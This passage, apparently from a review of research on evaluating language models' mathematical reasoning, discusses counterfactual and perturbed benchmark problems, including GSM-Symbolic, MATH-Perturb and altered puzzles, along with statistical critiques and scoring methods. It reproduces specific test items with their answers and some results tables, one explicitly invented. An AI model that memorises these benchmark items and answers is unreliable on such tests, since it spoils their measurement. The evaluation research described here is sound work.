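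They argued that reasoning and reciting can coexist, with many degrees in between, and did not conclude that the models were only reciting. On most tasks the models still did better than chance under the changed conditions, and models that were stronger on the normal version were usually stronger on the altered one too. The models they tested are long out of date, but researchers still use the method. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, answered critics who had used analogy problems with a shuffled alphabet, and presented evidence that models could solve those as well. *CogMath* (2025) told models to take "half" to mean one-third in word problems. If Ali has $21 and receives "half" of $100, he then has about $54, whereas the usual meaning of "half" gives $71. This kind of change was the main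 weakness of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) still compares number bases, using bases 7 and 10 with 32 attempts at each problem.

A model can fail a counterfactual task because it has missed the instruction. To check for this, Wu and colleagues added much easier questions about the same condition, such as which number comes next in base 9, where 20 follows 18. For the equations, the corresponding check is to solve x(x − 4) = 0. A solver who gives both solutions to this equation, but only 4 for x(x + 1) = 5x, knows that an equation can have two solutions and how to read them off. The mistake must have come at an earlier step, most likely dividing by x.

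Unequal difficulty is harder to deal with. Wu and colleagues concede that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. Base 11 has an extra digit to handle, for example, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. The problem is worse for the equations, because x(x + 1) = 5x is quadratic and the other three are linear. Some solvers will get the quadratic wrong because they are bad at quadratics, so the examiner has to record which wrong answers a solver gives, as well as how many.

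### Writing the variants

Test writers have worked out rules for altering problems in this way. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, asked 17 people to collect simple puzzles and rewrite them so that each needed a completely different solution. Each new puzzle had to have only one reasonable answer and stay as close as possible to the original wording. In one original, two cars 300 km apart drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the question is when they meet. In the altered version they drive in opposite directions, so they never meet. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, followed similar rules to write variants of competition problems that the original method still solves and variants that it does not.

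When an altered problem is worded almost like the original, a model may treat the change as a typing error and answer the original problem instead. Yan and colleagues tested this by adding a statement that the problems were correct and should be followed literally. On the text problems, scores for the altered versions were on average 52 points lower than for the originals without the statement and 47 points lower with it, so assumed typing errors can explain only a small part of the drop. The statement also lowered some models' scores on the originals, because they became too strict about wording.

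The equations give a solver little reason to suspect a typing error, but a solver might read "solve for x" as a request for one value and stop at 4. The instruction should therefore be "find all real solutions". It should appear on all four equations, because using it only on the quadratic would hint that it has more than one solution.

### Three kinds of score

The simplest score is accuracy, the percentage of correct answers. The examiner reports it separately for originals, same-method variants, control items and method-breaking variants. An answer to x(x + 1) = 5x counts as correct only if it includes both solutions.

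The old-method share is the fraction of wrong answers on method-breaking variants that are old-method answers. The idea that a wrong answer can identify the procedure behind it has a long history in research on arithmetic. In the 1970s, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton built BUGGY, a program that modelled children's mistakes. For example, a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will get 25 for 52 − 37, and will make the same kind of mistake on other subtractions. *MalruleLib* (2026) continues this work with a large library of misconceptions written as programs that generate the answers each misconception leads to.

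The old method's answer to a changed problem can differ from the original problem's answer, which a model might repeat from memory without using any method. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem rewritten so that the correct answer changed from 20 to −1. A model worked out −1, rejected it on the grounds that the number could not be negative, and returned to 20. Huang and colleagues count answers that match the original one, which helps detect this behaviour but does not measure use of the old method. In the family above, repeating the original answer cannot be told apart from using the old method, because dividing by x also gives 4. Replacing the last equation with x(x + 1) = 7x would separate them, since the old method then gives 6.

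The last score, the shortcut difference, is the percentage of original items on which the solver takes the shortcut minus the percentage of control items on which it does. The shortcut helps on the originals but not on the control items. The examiner reads the working and notes whether the solver divided first, as someone marking the three-phase test would. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) uses a related measure, the number of steps in a correct solution. Step counts are easier to automate, but a solution may be long only because it contains a lot of explanation.

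The following results are invented. Each solver has answered 100 items of each kind:

| Invented result | Solver A | Solver B |
|---|---|---|
| Originals correct | 95 | 95 |
| Same-method variants correct | 94 | 94 |
| Control items correct | 92 | 93 |
| Method-breaking variants correct | 40 | 70 |
| Old-method answers among the errors | 48 of 60 | 3 of 30 |
| **Old-method share** | **80%** | **10%** |
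| Divided first on originals | 97 | 85 |
| Divided first on control items | 95 | 20 |
| **Shortcut difference** | **2 points** | **65 points** |

These solvers would look equally good on a benchmark made up of originals and same-method variants, but the other results suggest that they know the method in quite different ways. Solver A divides first almost regardless of whether it helps, and on 48 of the 100 method-breaking variants it gives exactly the answer that dividing would produce. This is evidence that A mostly relies on a template. But it got 40 of these variants right, so it doesn't rely on the template alone. It may know the condition on the divisor but apply it unreliably, or it may use the template only when the equation looks familiar enough.

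Solver B's profile suggests deeper knowledge of the method. It usually divides first where this helps and seldom where it does not, and it rarely loses a solution by dividing. It still got 30 of the method-breaking variants wrong, but 27 of those errors must have other causes, such as slips in the algebra. These 27 errors are evidence that B is unreliable at quadratics, which is a different weakness from misapplying the original method. The scores cannot show whether B understands the method or has only stored more rules about it.

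With so few errors, the old-method shares are rough estimates. If the items are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 68% to 88% for Solver A and about 3% to 26% for Solver B. These ranges are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Independence matters because 100 lightly altered copies of x(x + 1) = 5x would be much weaker evidence than 100 problems about different methods.

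### Why one score is not enough

Each candidate for a single overall score is misleading for some plausible solver. Average accuracy over all four kinds of item, for example, is 80% for Solver A and 88% for Solver B. A solver who got 80 items of each kind right would have the same average as A but would show no sign of depending on a template.

Accuracy on method-breaking variants is a better measure, but it can't distinguish a misapplied method from a lack of skill. Suppose Solver C gets 40 of these variants right, the same as Solver A, but only 6 of its 60 errors are old-method answers. C's main problem is probably with quadratics, so more practice at factorising might help it, whereas A needs to learn when dividing is safe.

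The old-method share is misleading when there are few errors. A solver who gets 98 method-breaking variants right and gives the old-method answer to the other two has a share of 100%, which looks worse than A's 80%. But this solver misapplied the method twice and A did so 48 times, so the examiner should always report the counts as well.

A shortcut difference of zero can mean that the solver always takes the shortcut or that it never does. *SenseMath* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test, in which models were asked whether a shortcut would help. GPT-4o-mini answered yes for every suitable problem and every control item, so its difference was zero. A solver that uses the standard method throughout, as many accurate Spanish students did, also scores zero, but that is no evidence that it would misapply a shortcut.

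Even separate accuracy scores for each kind of item can hide changes on individual problems. Zhao and colleagues reversed existing problems by giving the original answer and asking for one of the original numbers. For example, the reversed form of 3(x + 1) = 15 would give x = 4 and ask what number multiplies the bracket. On a set of competition-style problems, the model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 59.0% on both the originals and the reversed versions. Yet several models, including some in the Qwen family, solved some problems only in their original form and others only in reverse. These gains and losses partly cancelled out in the averages.

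The examiner should therefore keep the results of each family together. Solver A got 5 originals and 60 method-breaking variants wrong, so it solved the original but not the method-breaking variant in between 55 and 60 families. The examiner should check these families for misapplied methods, because A has shown in each that it can use the method where it works. Language models can also answer the same question differently on different runs, so the examiner needs several attempts at each equation to tell an occasional slip from a regular mistake.

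## New numbers and wording, same method

Same-method variants are the easiest of the four kinds of item to produce, because a computer can generate thousands of them. They test only whether a model that solves a problem can also solve it with other numbers, names or phrasing.

### From one problem to thousands

GSM8K is a benchmark of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In one of them, a boy has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A tube of bouncy balls brings his total to 62 toys, and the question is how many balls were in the tube. The solution is to add the three numbers, which gives 48, and subtract that from 62 to get 14.

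To make variants, a researcher replaces the numbers with variables, so that there are x blocks, y animals, z rings and t toys in total. The answer is t − (x + y + z). The researcher sets a range for each variable and adds any conditions needed to keep the answer a whole number. The result is a generator, which consists of a text with gaps and a formula for the answer. A computer can fill the gaps repeatedly to make new variants. One variant has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and 238 toys, so the answer is 90.

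*Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (Srivastava, M B and colleagues, 2024) creates new versions of 2,060 of the 5,000 test problems in MATH, a benchmark harder than GSM8K. One original problem is to find the probability that the two E's are not next to each other when the letters of SIXTEEN are arranged at random, which is 5/7. Each new version replaces SIXTEEN with a random string of 6 to 16 letters that contains exactly two E's. For n letters, the answer is (n − 2)/n. GPT-4 solved the original but only one of three new versions.

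They counted a problem as solved only if the model got the original and all three new versions right. Models scored 58–80% lower this way than on the originals alone. But this measure is harsh. A model with an 80% chance of solving any version of any problem would get all four right only 41% of the time, so its score would fall by about half even if it had memorised nothing. Srivastava and colleagues also used simple prompts, and they expected better ones to narrow the gap.

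For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems without help from language models. They matched this set, GSM1k, to GSM8K in number of steps and size of answers. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests that these models had partly memorised GSM8K. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, a small Microsoft model with a 6% drop, solved more than half of the new problems, which it could not have done by recalling GSM8K.

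### GSM-Symbolic

The study that drew the most attention was *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), from a group mostly at Apple. The researchers turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each. They tested 25 models, from small open-weight models, which anyone can download, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Each prompt began with the same eight worked examples.

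Most models did worse on the variants. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, solved 88% of the originals and 82.1% of the variants. GPT-4o barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%. Scores fell less when only the names changed than when the numbers did. Mirzadeh and colleagues divided the variants into 50 sets, each with one variant of every problem. Phi-3.5-mini's best and worst scores on these sets were about 15 percentage points apart.

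They suggested that some of the originals might have leaked into the models' training data. They also proposed a much broader hypothesis, that current models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead try to replicate reasoning steps from their training data.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that chance could produce much of this pattern. A score of 88 on 100 problems is a rough estimate of how often a model would solve problems of that kind. By their method, the true rate could be anywhere from about 80% to 93%, a range that includes 82.1%. They were also not surprised by the differences between the 50 sets, because a model that always chooses the right operations will still occasionally make arithmetic errors.

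Mirzadeh and colleagues used a statistical test that treats the score on the 100 originals as exact. In an appendix, they accept that their results are not statistically significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but they keep their own assumptions.

### The 2026 re-evaluation

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the test on 20 of the 25 models, all open-weight. They wanted a statistical method that accounts for how the variants are related. For example, a model that does badly on the toy problem will probably do badly on most of its variants too.

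They used a mixed-effects model, a statistical model that combines an effect common to all problems with effects that differ from problem to problem. For each language model, it has this form:

log-odds of a correct answer = a + uᵢ + b·v

Here a sets the language model's general level of success, and uᵢ adjusts for how easy problem i is. The original and its 50 variants share the same uᵢ. Because v is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant, b measures how much harder or easier the variants are than the originals, after adjusting for differences between problems.

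It is easier to read b as an odds ratio. Suppose a language model has an 80% chance of solving an original, or odds of 4 to 1. An odds ratio of 0.5 means its odds of solving a variant are half that, 2 to 1, which is a 67% chance. An odds ratio of 1 means no change.

Długosz and colleagues tested whether b could be due to luck in the choice of problems by drawing 100 problems at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and refitting the statistical model. They did this 2,000 times for each language model. They called a change significant if b fell on the same side of zero in more than 97.5% of the usable results.

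Only 8 of the 20 models had a significant change in score, and all 8 scored worse on the variants. With 20 models and this threshold, about one significant change is likely by chance alone. After a correction for this, only phi-2 still had a significant drop, from 60% on the originals to 39.7% on the variants.

These results undermine a claim about language models in general, but they do not show that the other models were unaffected. With only 100 originals, a real drop of a few points is hard to detect, and making more variants of the same problems doesn't help much. Nineteen of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points, which looks like more than chance. But every model answered the same 100 originals, so if these were slightly easier than their variants, nearly every model would score lower on the variants without having memorised anything.

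### Larger numbers

There is good evidence that the original problems were easier. Ivanova and colleagues found that the generator for the toy problem chooses a total between 100 and 500, so it can never produce the original total of 62. To estimate the effect of the larger numbers, they measured how often two models made mistakes in addition. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in the problem right 82.1% of the time with the generator's ranges and 86.6% of the time with ranges closer to the original. That is a difference of 4.5 points, compared with the 5.9 points the model lost on the benchmark as a whole. For Llama-3-8B the difference was less than one point. Because the estimate covers only one generator, we can't tell from it how much of the overall drop came from arithmetic.

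Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this objection. They tried to keep the numbers close to the originals and reported that two of the models could add numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. But Długosz and colleagues compared all the whole numbers in the two sets of problems and found that those in the variants were clearly larger.

They then scored each problem by the size of its numbers, adding up their base-10 logarithms. The score rises by 1 whenever one of the numbers becomes ten times larger. The original toy problem, with 31, 8, 9 and 62, scores about 5.1, and the variant with 71, 47, 30 and 238 scores about 7.4. They added this score to the statistical model to estimate how much harder the variants were than originals with numbers of the same size.

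These are the results for the eight models with significant drops, before the correction for testing 20 models:

| Model | Originals correct | Variants correct | Odds ratio | Odds ratio allowing for number size | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| gemma-2b | 19% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
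| gemma-2-9b | 69% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| gemma-7b-it | 31% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

After controlling for the size of the numbers, the drop was no longer statistically significant in half of the cases, but number size did not necessarily explain the whole drop in each of them. It explained a good part of the drop for Phi-3.5-mini. For gemma-2b, the odds ratio hardly changed, and the p-value only moved from just below the significance threshold to just above it.

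### Why the eight models got worse

Długosz and colleagues next changed the format of the eight worked examples. In one version they reworded the solutions in ordinary English. In another they set out each solution under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". In two more, the model wrote a short Python program, with or without a similar structure, and a computer ran the program to get the answer.

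For five of the eight models (gemma-2-9b, Mathstral, Llama-3-8B, gemma-7b-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct), the drop was no longer significant in any of the four new formats, so the lack of reasoning found with the original examples was not very general. The drop remained significant for phi-2 in both English formats, for gemma-2b with the reworded solutions and, very narrowly, for Phi-3.5-mini in the simpler program format.

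The causes seem to differ between models. When phi-2 wrote programs in the simpler format, it solved 63% of the originals and 66.6% of the variants. It could evidently choose the right operations for new numbers, but it often made mistakes when it did the calculations itself. Długosz and colleagues attribute this to weak arithmetic, but that doesn't explain why phi-2 did nearly as well on the originals with written working as with programs. It may have seen the originals' calculations in training, which would have made up for weak arithmetic on those problems only. Zhang and colleagues' evidence that the Phi models had overfitted to GSM8K fits this explanation.

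Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral scored lower on the variants than on the originals only in the original format, where the size of the numbers made no significant difference. Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation except that these models were reproducing patterns from their training data. Llama-3-8B often gave no answer in the two new English formats, and its score on the original problems fell from 55% to 21% and 16%. Długosz and colleagues suggest that it struggled to follow an unfamiliar format while solving a problem. The fact that its scores in those formats didn't drop on the variants is therefore weak evidence that it could handle new numbers. Its results with programs are better evidence, because it did slightly better on the variants than on the originals.

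They also suggest that gemma-2b had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to which object, because the drop disappeared when the examples listed the quantities under headings. The scores give this only limited support, since the drop disappeared mainly because the model did worse on the originals. With reworded solutions, gemma-2b solved 21% of the originals and 10.9% of the variants. With headings, it solved 12% of the originals and 14.5% of the variants.

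An accuracy score can count two different mistakes as one wrong answer. On the 238-toy variant of the toy problem, Mistral-7B-Instruct added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158, got −80 and concluded that the problem contained an error. The first mistake is a slip in arithmetic, but subtracting the wrong way round is more serious because it suggests that the model was no longer tracking the purpose of the subtraction.

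### New wording and extra sentences

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, August 2026) used the same 100 problems to test changes of wording in graded steps. It tested four models on 4,473 altered problems: o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and the small open-weight model phi4-mini. Paraphrasing did little harm. On a score that gives more weight to heavier rewording, the models were only two to four points below their accuracy on the originals. Spelling mistakes and other noise hurt phi4-mini more, and irrelevant context hurt GPT-4o-mini more.

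The paraphrases kept the original numbers, so a model that had memorised an answer could still give it. A variant with new wording and new numbers is harder to solve from memory.

Golsefid also gave some problems an impossible premise, so they had no valid answer. Three of the models detected this only 7–8% of the time and usually did the calculation anyway. The strongest, o4-mini, did no better than GPT-4o-mini. These altered problems are not same-method variants, and a model that handles paraphrases very reliably can still fail them.

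The effect of irrelevant information is harder to interpret. Mirzadeh and colleagues added statements that do not affect the answer, for example that five of the kiwis someone picked were a bit smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five small kiwis. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2025) instead inserted sentences from unrelated problems. Adding one sentence that contained a number lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 only from 97.4% to 95.7%, but several small models lost 10 points or more. Sentences without numbers had much less effect.

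The large drops in the Apple study may be partly due to ambiguity. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a new version of the experiment, run in March 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant statements, so Opus wrote 945 new ones. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked the added statements and judged only 117 of them to be irrelevant. One that it rejected mentioned that the same bags had held 8 kg each last season, which a careful reader might take as a hint about their current weight. On the 117 remaining problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and the drops were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

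This is good evidence that many of the added statements were ambiguous, but the judge was a language model, and it may have rejected some statements because they mislead language models, even though a person would see that they are irrelevant. The kiwi example is hard to excuse as ambiguous, since small kiwis still count as kiwis.

### Answers without a question

Sun and colleagues also tested memory more directly. They deleted the last sentence of each GSM8K problem, which usually contains the question. One problem was reduced to three facts: Josh bought a house for $80,000, spent $50,000 on repairs and increased its value by 150%. The 13 models still gave the answer to the missing question for 20–37% of the problems, with GPT-4o highest at 36.6%. Sun and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had memorised problems or were matching patterns.

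The models could also have guessed the question. For example, anyone who reads about Josh's house will probably work out his profit, which is what the original problem asks for. The scores suggest guessing. Without the question, all 13 models, from the tiny gemma-2-2b to o3, score between 30% and 40% of what they score with it. If memory were the main cause, this share should vary more, because the models differ greatly in size and training. A steady share is more likely if about a third of the problems have an obvious question. Deleting the question from newly generated variants would be a better test, because a model could still guess the question but could not remember the answer.

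### What failing and passing show

Variants of grade-school problems no longer reveal much about the leading models. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* treats the ordinary variants, with new names and numbers, as saturated, meaning that models score too high for the benchmark to tell them apart. Its models date from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have appeared since. Some of the high scores may come from training on the published variants, but leading models could already solve new problems of this kind in 2024, as GSM1k showed. Testing models with altered problems still works when the problems are harder, such as Huang and colleagues' altered competition problems.

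A model that solves an original problem but fails its variants may have memorised the original, may be bad at arithmetic with larger numbers, or may depend on a particular format. An examiner can separate these explanations by keeping the numbers the same size, letting the model use a calculator and trying more than one format. If accuracy still drops on the variants with all three controls in place, that is fairly strong evidence that the model memorised particular problems.

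A model can sometimes solve every version of a problem with only superficial procedural knowledge, so success is easy to overrate. Srivastava and colleagues argued that a model that solves several versions has very probably reasoned properly, because it is unlikely to get them all right by chance. But it could also get them right by using a stored rule. Their generator works out the answer to every version of the SIXTEEN problem by subtracting 2 from the number of letters and dividing the result by the number of letters. A model that had stored this rule would pass every time without knowing anything about arrangements.

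The stored rule works only because every word in the test has exactly two E's. For ELEVEN, which has three, the rule gives 2/3, but the correct probability that no two E's are next to each other is 1/5.

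## Small changes that make the familiar method fail

Changing SIXTEEN to ELEVEN is a small edit, but a rule that works for every word with exactly two E's then fails, because ELEVEN has three. A computer can't generate such variants from the original problem's formula, because that formula is the method that has to fail. People have therefore written or checked most of these variants by hand, and the collections are small.

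### 279 problems in three versions

To build MATH-Perturb, Huang and colleagues took 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark and wrote two variants of each, one that the original method still solves and one that it doesn't. Both variants had to stay as close as possible to the original wording but have a different answer, so a model could not score by repeating an answer it remembered.

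Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote the variants. They double-checked their own variants, and another writer then checked each answer independently. The edits were small enough that when the team used a method-breaking variant to search for the most similar of the 279 originals, the search nearly always ranked the one it was based on first.

They tested 18 models, which wrote out their working but could not run code, since a short program that tries every possibility solves many of these problems. These are the percentages that ten of the models solved:

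| Model | Originals | Same-method variants | Method-breaking variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 88.2 | 82.8 | 67.0 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8 | 77.4 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 |
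| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

All 18 models scored lower on the method-breaking variants than on the originals, by 5 to 32 percentage points. The same-method variants show that the new numbers and wording were not the main cause. O1-mini, for example, scored slightly higher on them than on the originals, but 16 points lower on the method-breaking variants.

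Memory of particular problems does not explain o1-mini's drop well either. MATH has a training part, which developers may train models on, and a test part, which they are supposed to keep for testing. MetaMath-13B had evidently memorised many of the training problems, since it solved 32% of the originals from the training part but only 7% of their same-method variants and 5% of the originals from the test part. On variants where the familiar method fails, o1-mini dropped from 94% to 79% for training problems and from 95% to 77% for test problems, so it did no worse on variants of problems it was more likely to have seen. This isn't conclusive, because the test problems are public too.

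### From 1/12 to 1/36

In one of the original problems, ten people sit around a round table, and someone picks three of them at random to give a presentation. The solver must find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to pick three people from ten. Each group of three neighbours has a different person in the middle, so there are 10 such groups, and the probability is 10/120 = 1/12.

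In the method-breaking variant, the three people present in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the second presenter sits next to both the first and the third. Because order matters, there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible choices. Any of the ten people can be second, and that person's two neighbours can present in either order, which gives 10 × 2 = 20 suitable choices. The probability is 20/720 = 1/36.

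In a reply that Huang and colleagues reproduce, Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the new conditions correctly. It then wrote that all three people must sit consecutively, but left out that the middle person must also present second, which happens in only two of the six possible orders. It therefore solved the original problem and answered 1/12, which is three times too high. The model got the variant right in half of 20 attempts, and about 3 of its 10 wrong answers came from this mistake.

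The model could also have remembered the answer 1/12 from the original problem. But its working suggests that it used the old method, because it began with the new conditions and wrongly reduced them to the original condition.

Huang and colleagues also count a different kind of mistake as memorisation. One original problem asks for all integers n that satisfy ⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The only solution is 5. The variant replaces the divisors 4 and 2 with 9 and 3, and asks only for the smallest solution, which is 10. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini gave all the solutions it had found instead of the smallest. In the attempt they reproduce, it found 10 and 13, both correct solutions of the new equation. It had handled the change to the mathematics but still followed the original instruction to find every solution. An examiner interested in procedural knowledge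 should count such mistakes separately from old-method answers.

### How many errors came from memorised methods

Huang and colleagues looked for memorised methods in problems where a model solved the original or the same-method variant but failed the variant that breaks the method. There were 56 such problems for o1-mini and 115 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They inspected 20 errors by each model and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to memorisation.

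These percentages represent only 8 and 5 errors, each from a sample of 20. The 95% confidence intervals are about 22% to 61% for o1-mini and 11% to 47% for Claude, so we can't tell from these samples which model relied more on memorised methods. Huang and colleagues expect memorisation to become a more prominent cause of errors as models improve, because stronger models make fewer mistakes of other kinds. That is plausible, but two samples this small are little evidence for it.

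The estimates can still give a rough idea of how much memorisation lowered the scores. If 40% applies to all 56 of o1-mini's problems, memorisation accounts for about 22 of them, or 8 percentage points, which is half of the difference between its scores on the originals and the method-breaking variants. The same calculation for Claude gives 10 of the 26 points it lost. The other failures would have ordinary causes, such as algebra slips, missed cases or gaps in mathematical knowledge.

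Huang and colleagues also counted wrong answers that matched the answer to the original problem. These made up 9 of o1-mini's 60 errors on method-breaking variants and 13 of Claude's 171. This count leaves out cases where the old method gives a different answer on the variant than on the original problem. To calculate the share of errors that match the old method's result, the test writers would have had to work out in advance what that method gives on each variant.

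The models hardly ever copied out a remembered solution. Among all the answers that matched the original one, the researchers found only one case in which a model, the small Gemma 2 9B, wrote exactly the same reply to both problems.

### Showing the original solution

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues showed each model the original problem and its solution before asking it to solve a variant. This was a great help on the same-method variants, where Claude's score rose from 58% to 83% and GPT-4o's from 62% to 77%. The results on the method-breaking variants were more mixed:

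| Model | Without the original solution | With it | Newly solved | Newly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.7% | 49.5% | 57 | 27 |
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 43.0% | 41 | 31 |
| o1-mini | 78.5% | 78.5% | 24 | 24 |

The round-table problem shows how one solution can both help and mislead. The solution counts groups of neighbours by their middle person, which is also a good way to start on the variant. But a model that misses the change can copy the whole argument and answer 1/12. A solver who knows what each step is for can still use the middle person and recount the ordered choices.

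The benefit of seeing the original solution depends on its content. When the researchers instead showed the models a random solved problem from the same area of mathematics, Claude solved 41% of the variants that break the original method, GPT-4o 37% and o1-mini 76%. Each model solved fewer than it did with the original solution.

The harm is probably smaller than the number of newly failed problems suggests. Claude got the round-table variant right in only half of its attempts, so its result on that problem could change between two attempts with identical prompts. Some of o1-mini's 24 new failures may have the same cause. Repeating the test without the solution would show how many results change by chance.

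### Whether the altered problems are just harder

The main objection to MATH-Perturb is that a model could do worse on its method-breaking variants without relying on a template. Huang and colleagues deliberately made these variants require more advanced skills by raising the degree of polynomials, removing helpful symmetries and choosing numbers too large for checking every case. Even a mathematician who knows the original method deeply would find many of them harder.

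Greater difficulty can lower scores by this much. *RIDE* (2025) describes a model trained to make problems harder. After it rewrote 70 competition problems, the tested models' scores fell by an average of 22% of their original value, and even GPT-5's score fell. On the method-breaking variants in MATH-Perturb, o1-mini lost 17% of its original score. The two sets contain different problems, so these percentages aren't directly comparable, but they show that the objection is serious. The errors that Huang and colleagues inspected are better evidence of memorised methods than the drop in accuracy is.

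A more direct reply is to change problems in ways that make them no harder, or even easier. If models still do worse, difficulty is a much less likely explanation.

### Puzzles that become easier

Yan and colleagues made small changes to puzzles that were mostly at elementary-school level. In their altered puzzle about two cars, the cars drive apart and never meet, so no calculation is needed. Using the old method, which divides 300 km by the combined speed of 130 km/h, gives a wrong answer of about 2.3 hours.

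The test has 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese, and each model attempted every problem five times. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored 86% on the original problems, but on the altered versions o1 scored 30% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 23%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got about a quarter of the altered problems right, whether or not it reasoned at length before answering.

Some of these failures may come from treating every problem as solvable. Of the altered text problems, 32 have no solution, but o1 identified them as unsolvable in only 14% of its attempts and DeepSeek-R1 in 3%. These problems explain little of the overall drop, though. Without them, o1 would score 34% on the altered problems and DeepSeek-R1 28%, still far below their scores on the originals.

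Warning the models that a problem might be unusual helped a little. When they were given five other altered problems with solutions, o1's score rose from 30% to 44% and DeepSeek-R1's from 23% to 28%. Yan and colleagues did not count how many answers used the old method. They also gave no scores for people, many of whom would presumably get a few of these puzzles wrong too.

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines whether longer reasoning helps with altered problems. Developers train reasoning models to write long working before they answer, which makes them much better at competition mathematics. If altered problems were merely difficult, this training should help with them too.

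The test includes 80 puzzles based on ten well-known ideas, most of them altered to be much simpler. In the classic rabbit problem, pairs of rabbits breed every month and their number follows the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, ...). In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so there is never more than one pair. One reasoning model interpreted "permanently" as "temporarily" and used the Fibonacci sequence again.

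The test also has 84 competition problems with changed conditions, 50 from MATH and 34 from AIME, a difficult American school competition. A language model proposed 1,100 changes, another model filtered them, and a person with mathematical expertise checked those that remained. In one changed problem, z is a positive real number, but models treated it as a complex number, as in the original.

Each model answered every question 16 times. These are the percentages correct with and without long reasoning:

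| Model, or pair of related models | Puzzles, short reasoning | Puzzles, long reasoning | Altered AIME, short reasoning | Altered AIME, long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 | 43.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 | 42.7 | 20.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 | 50.7 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 54.0 | 50.6 | 45.6 | 39.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 | 52.2 | 46.1 |
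| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 30.2 | 38.4 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

Longer reasoning lowered the score in eleven of the twelve comparisons, though some of the differences were small. The difficulty of the altered problems alone would not easily explain this.

Qwen3-32B often failed the puzzles even after taking the changed condition into account, so misreading the question was not its main problem. Jang and colleagues had a language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each reply and judge whether the reply took the changed condition into account. With long reasoning, 96% of Qwen3-32B's replies to the puzzles did, but only 38% of those were correct. With short reasoning, only 84% did, but 74% of those were correct.

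Jang and colleagues also measured how much of the working resembled the solution to the original problem. They used a program that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, so that texts can be compared by calculation. If a reply has *p* paragraphs, the measure is

share of old reasoning = (paragraphs more similar to the original solution than to the new one) / *p*

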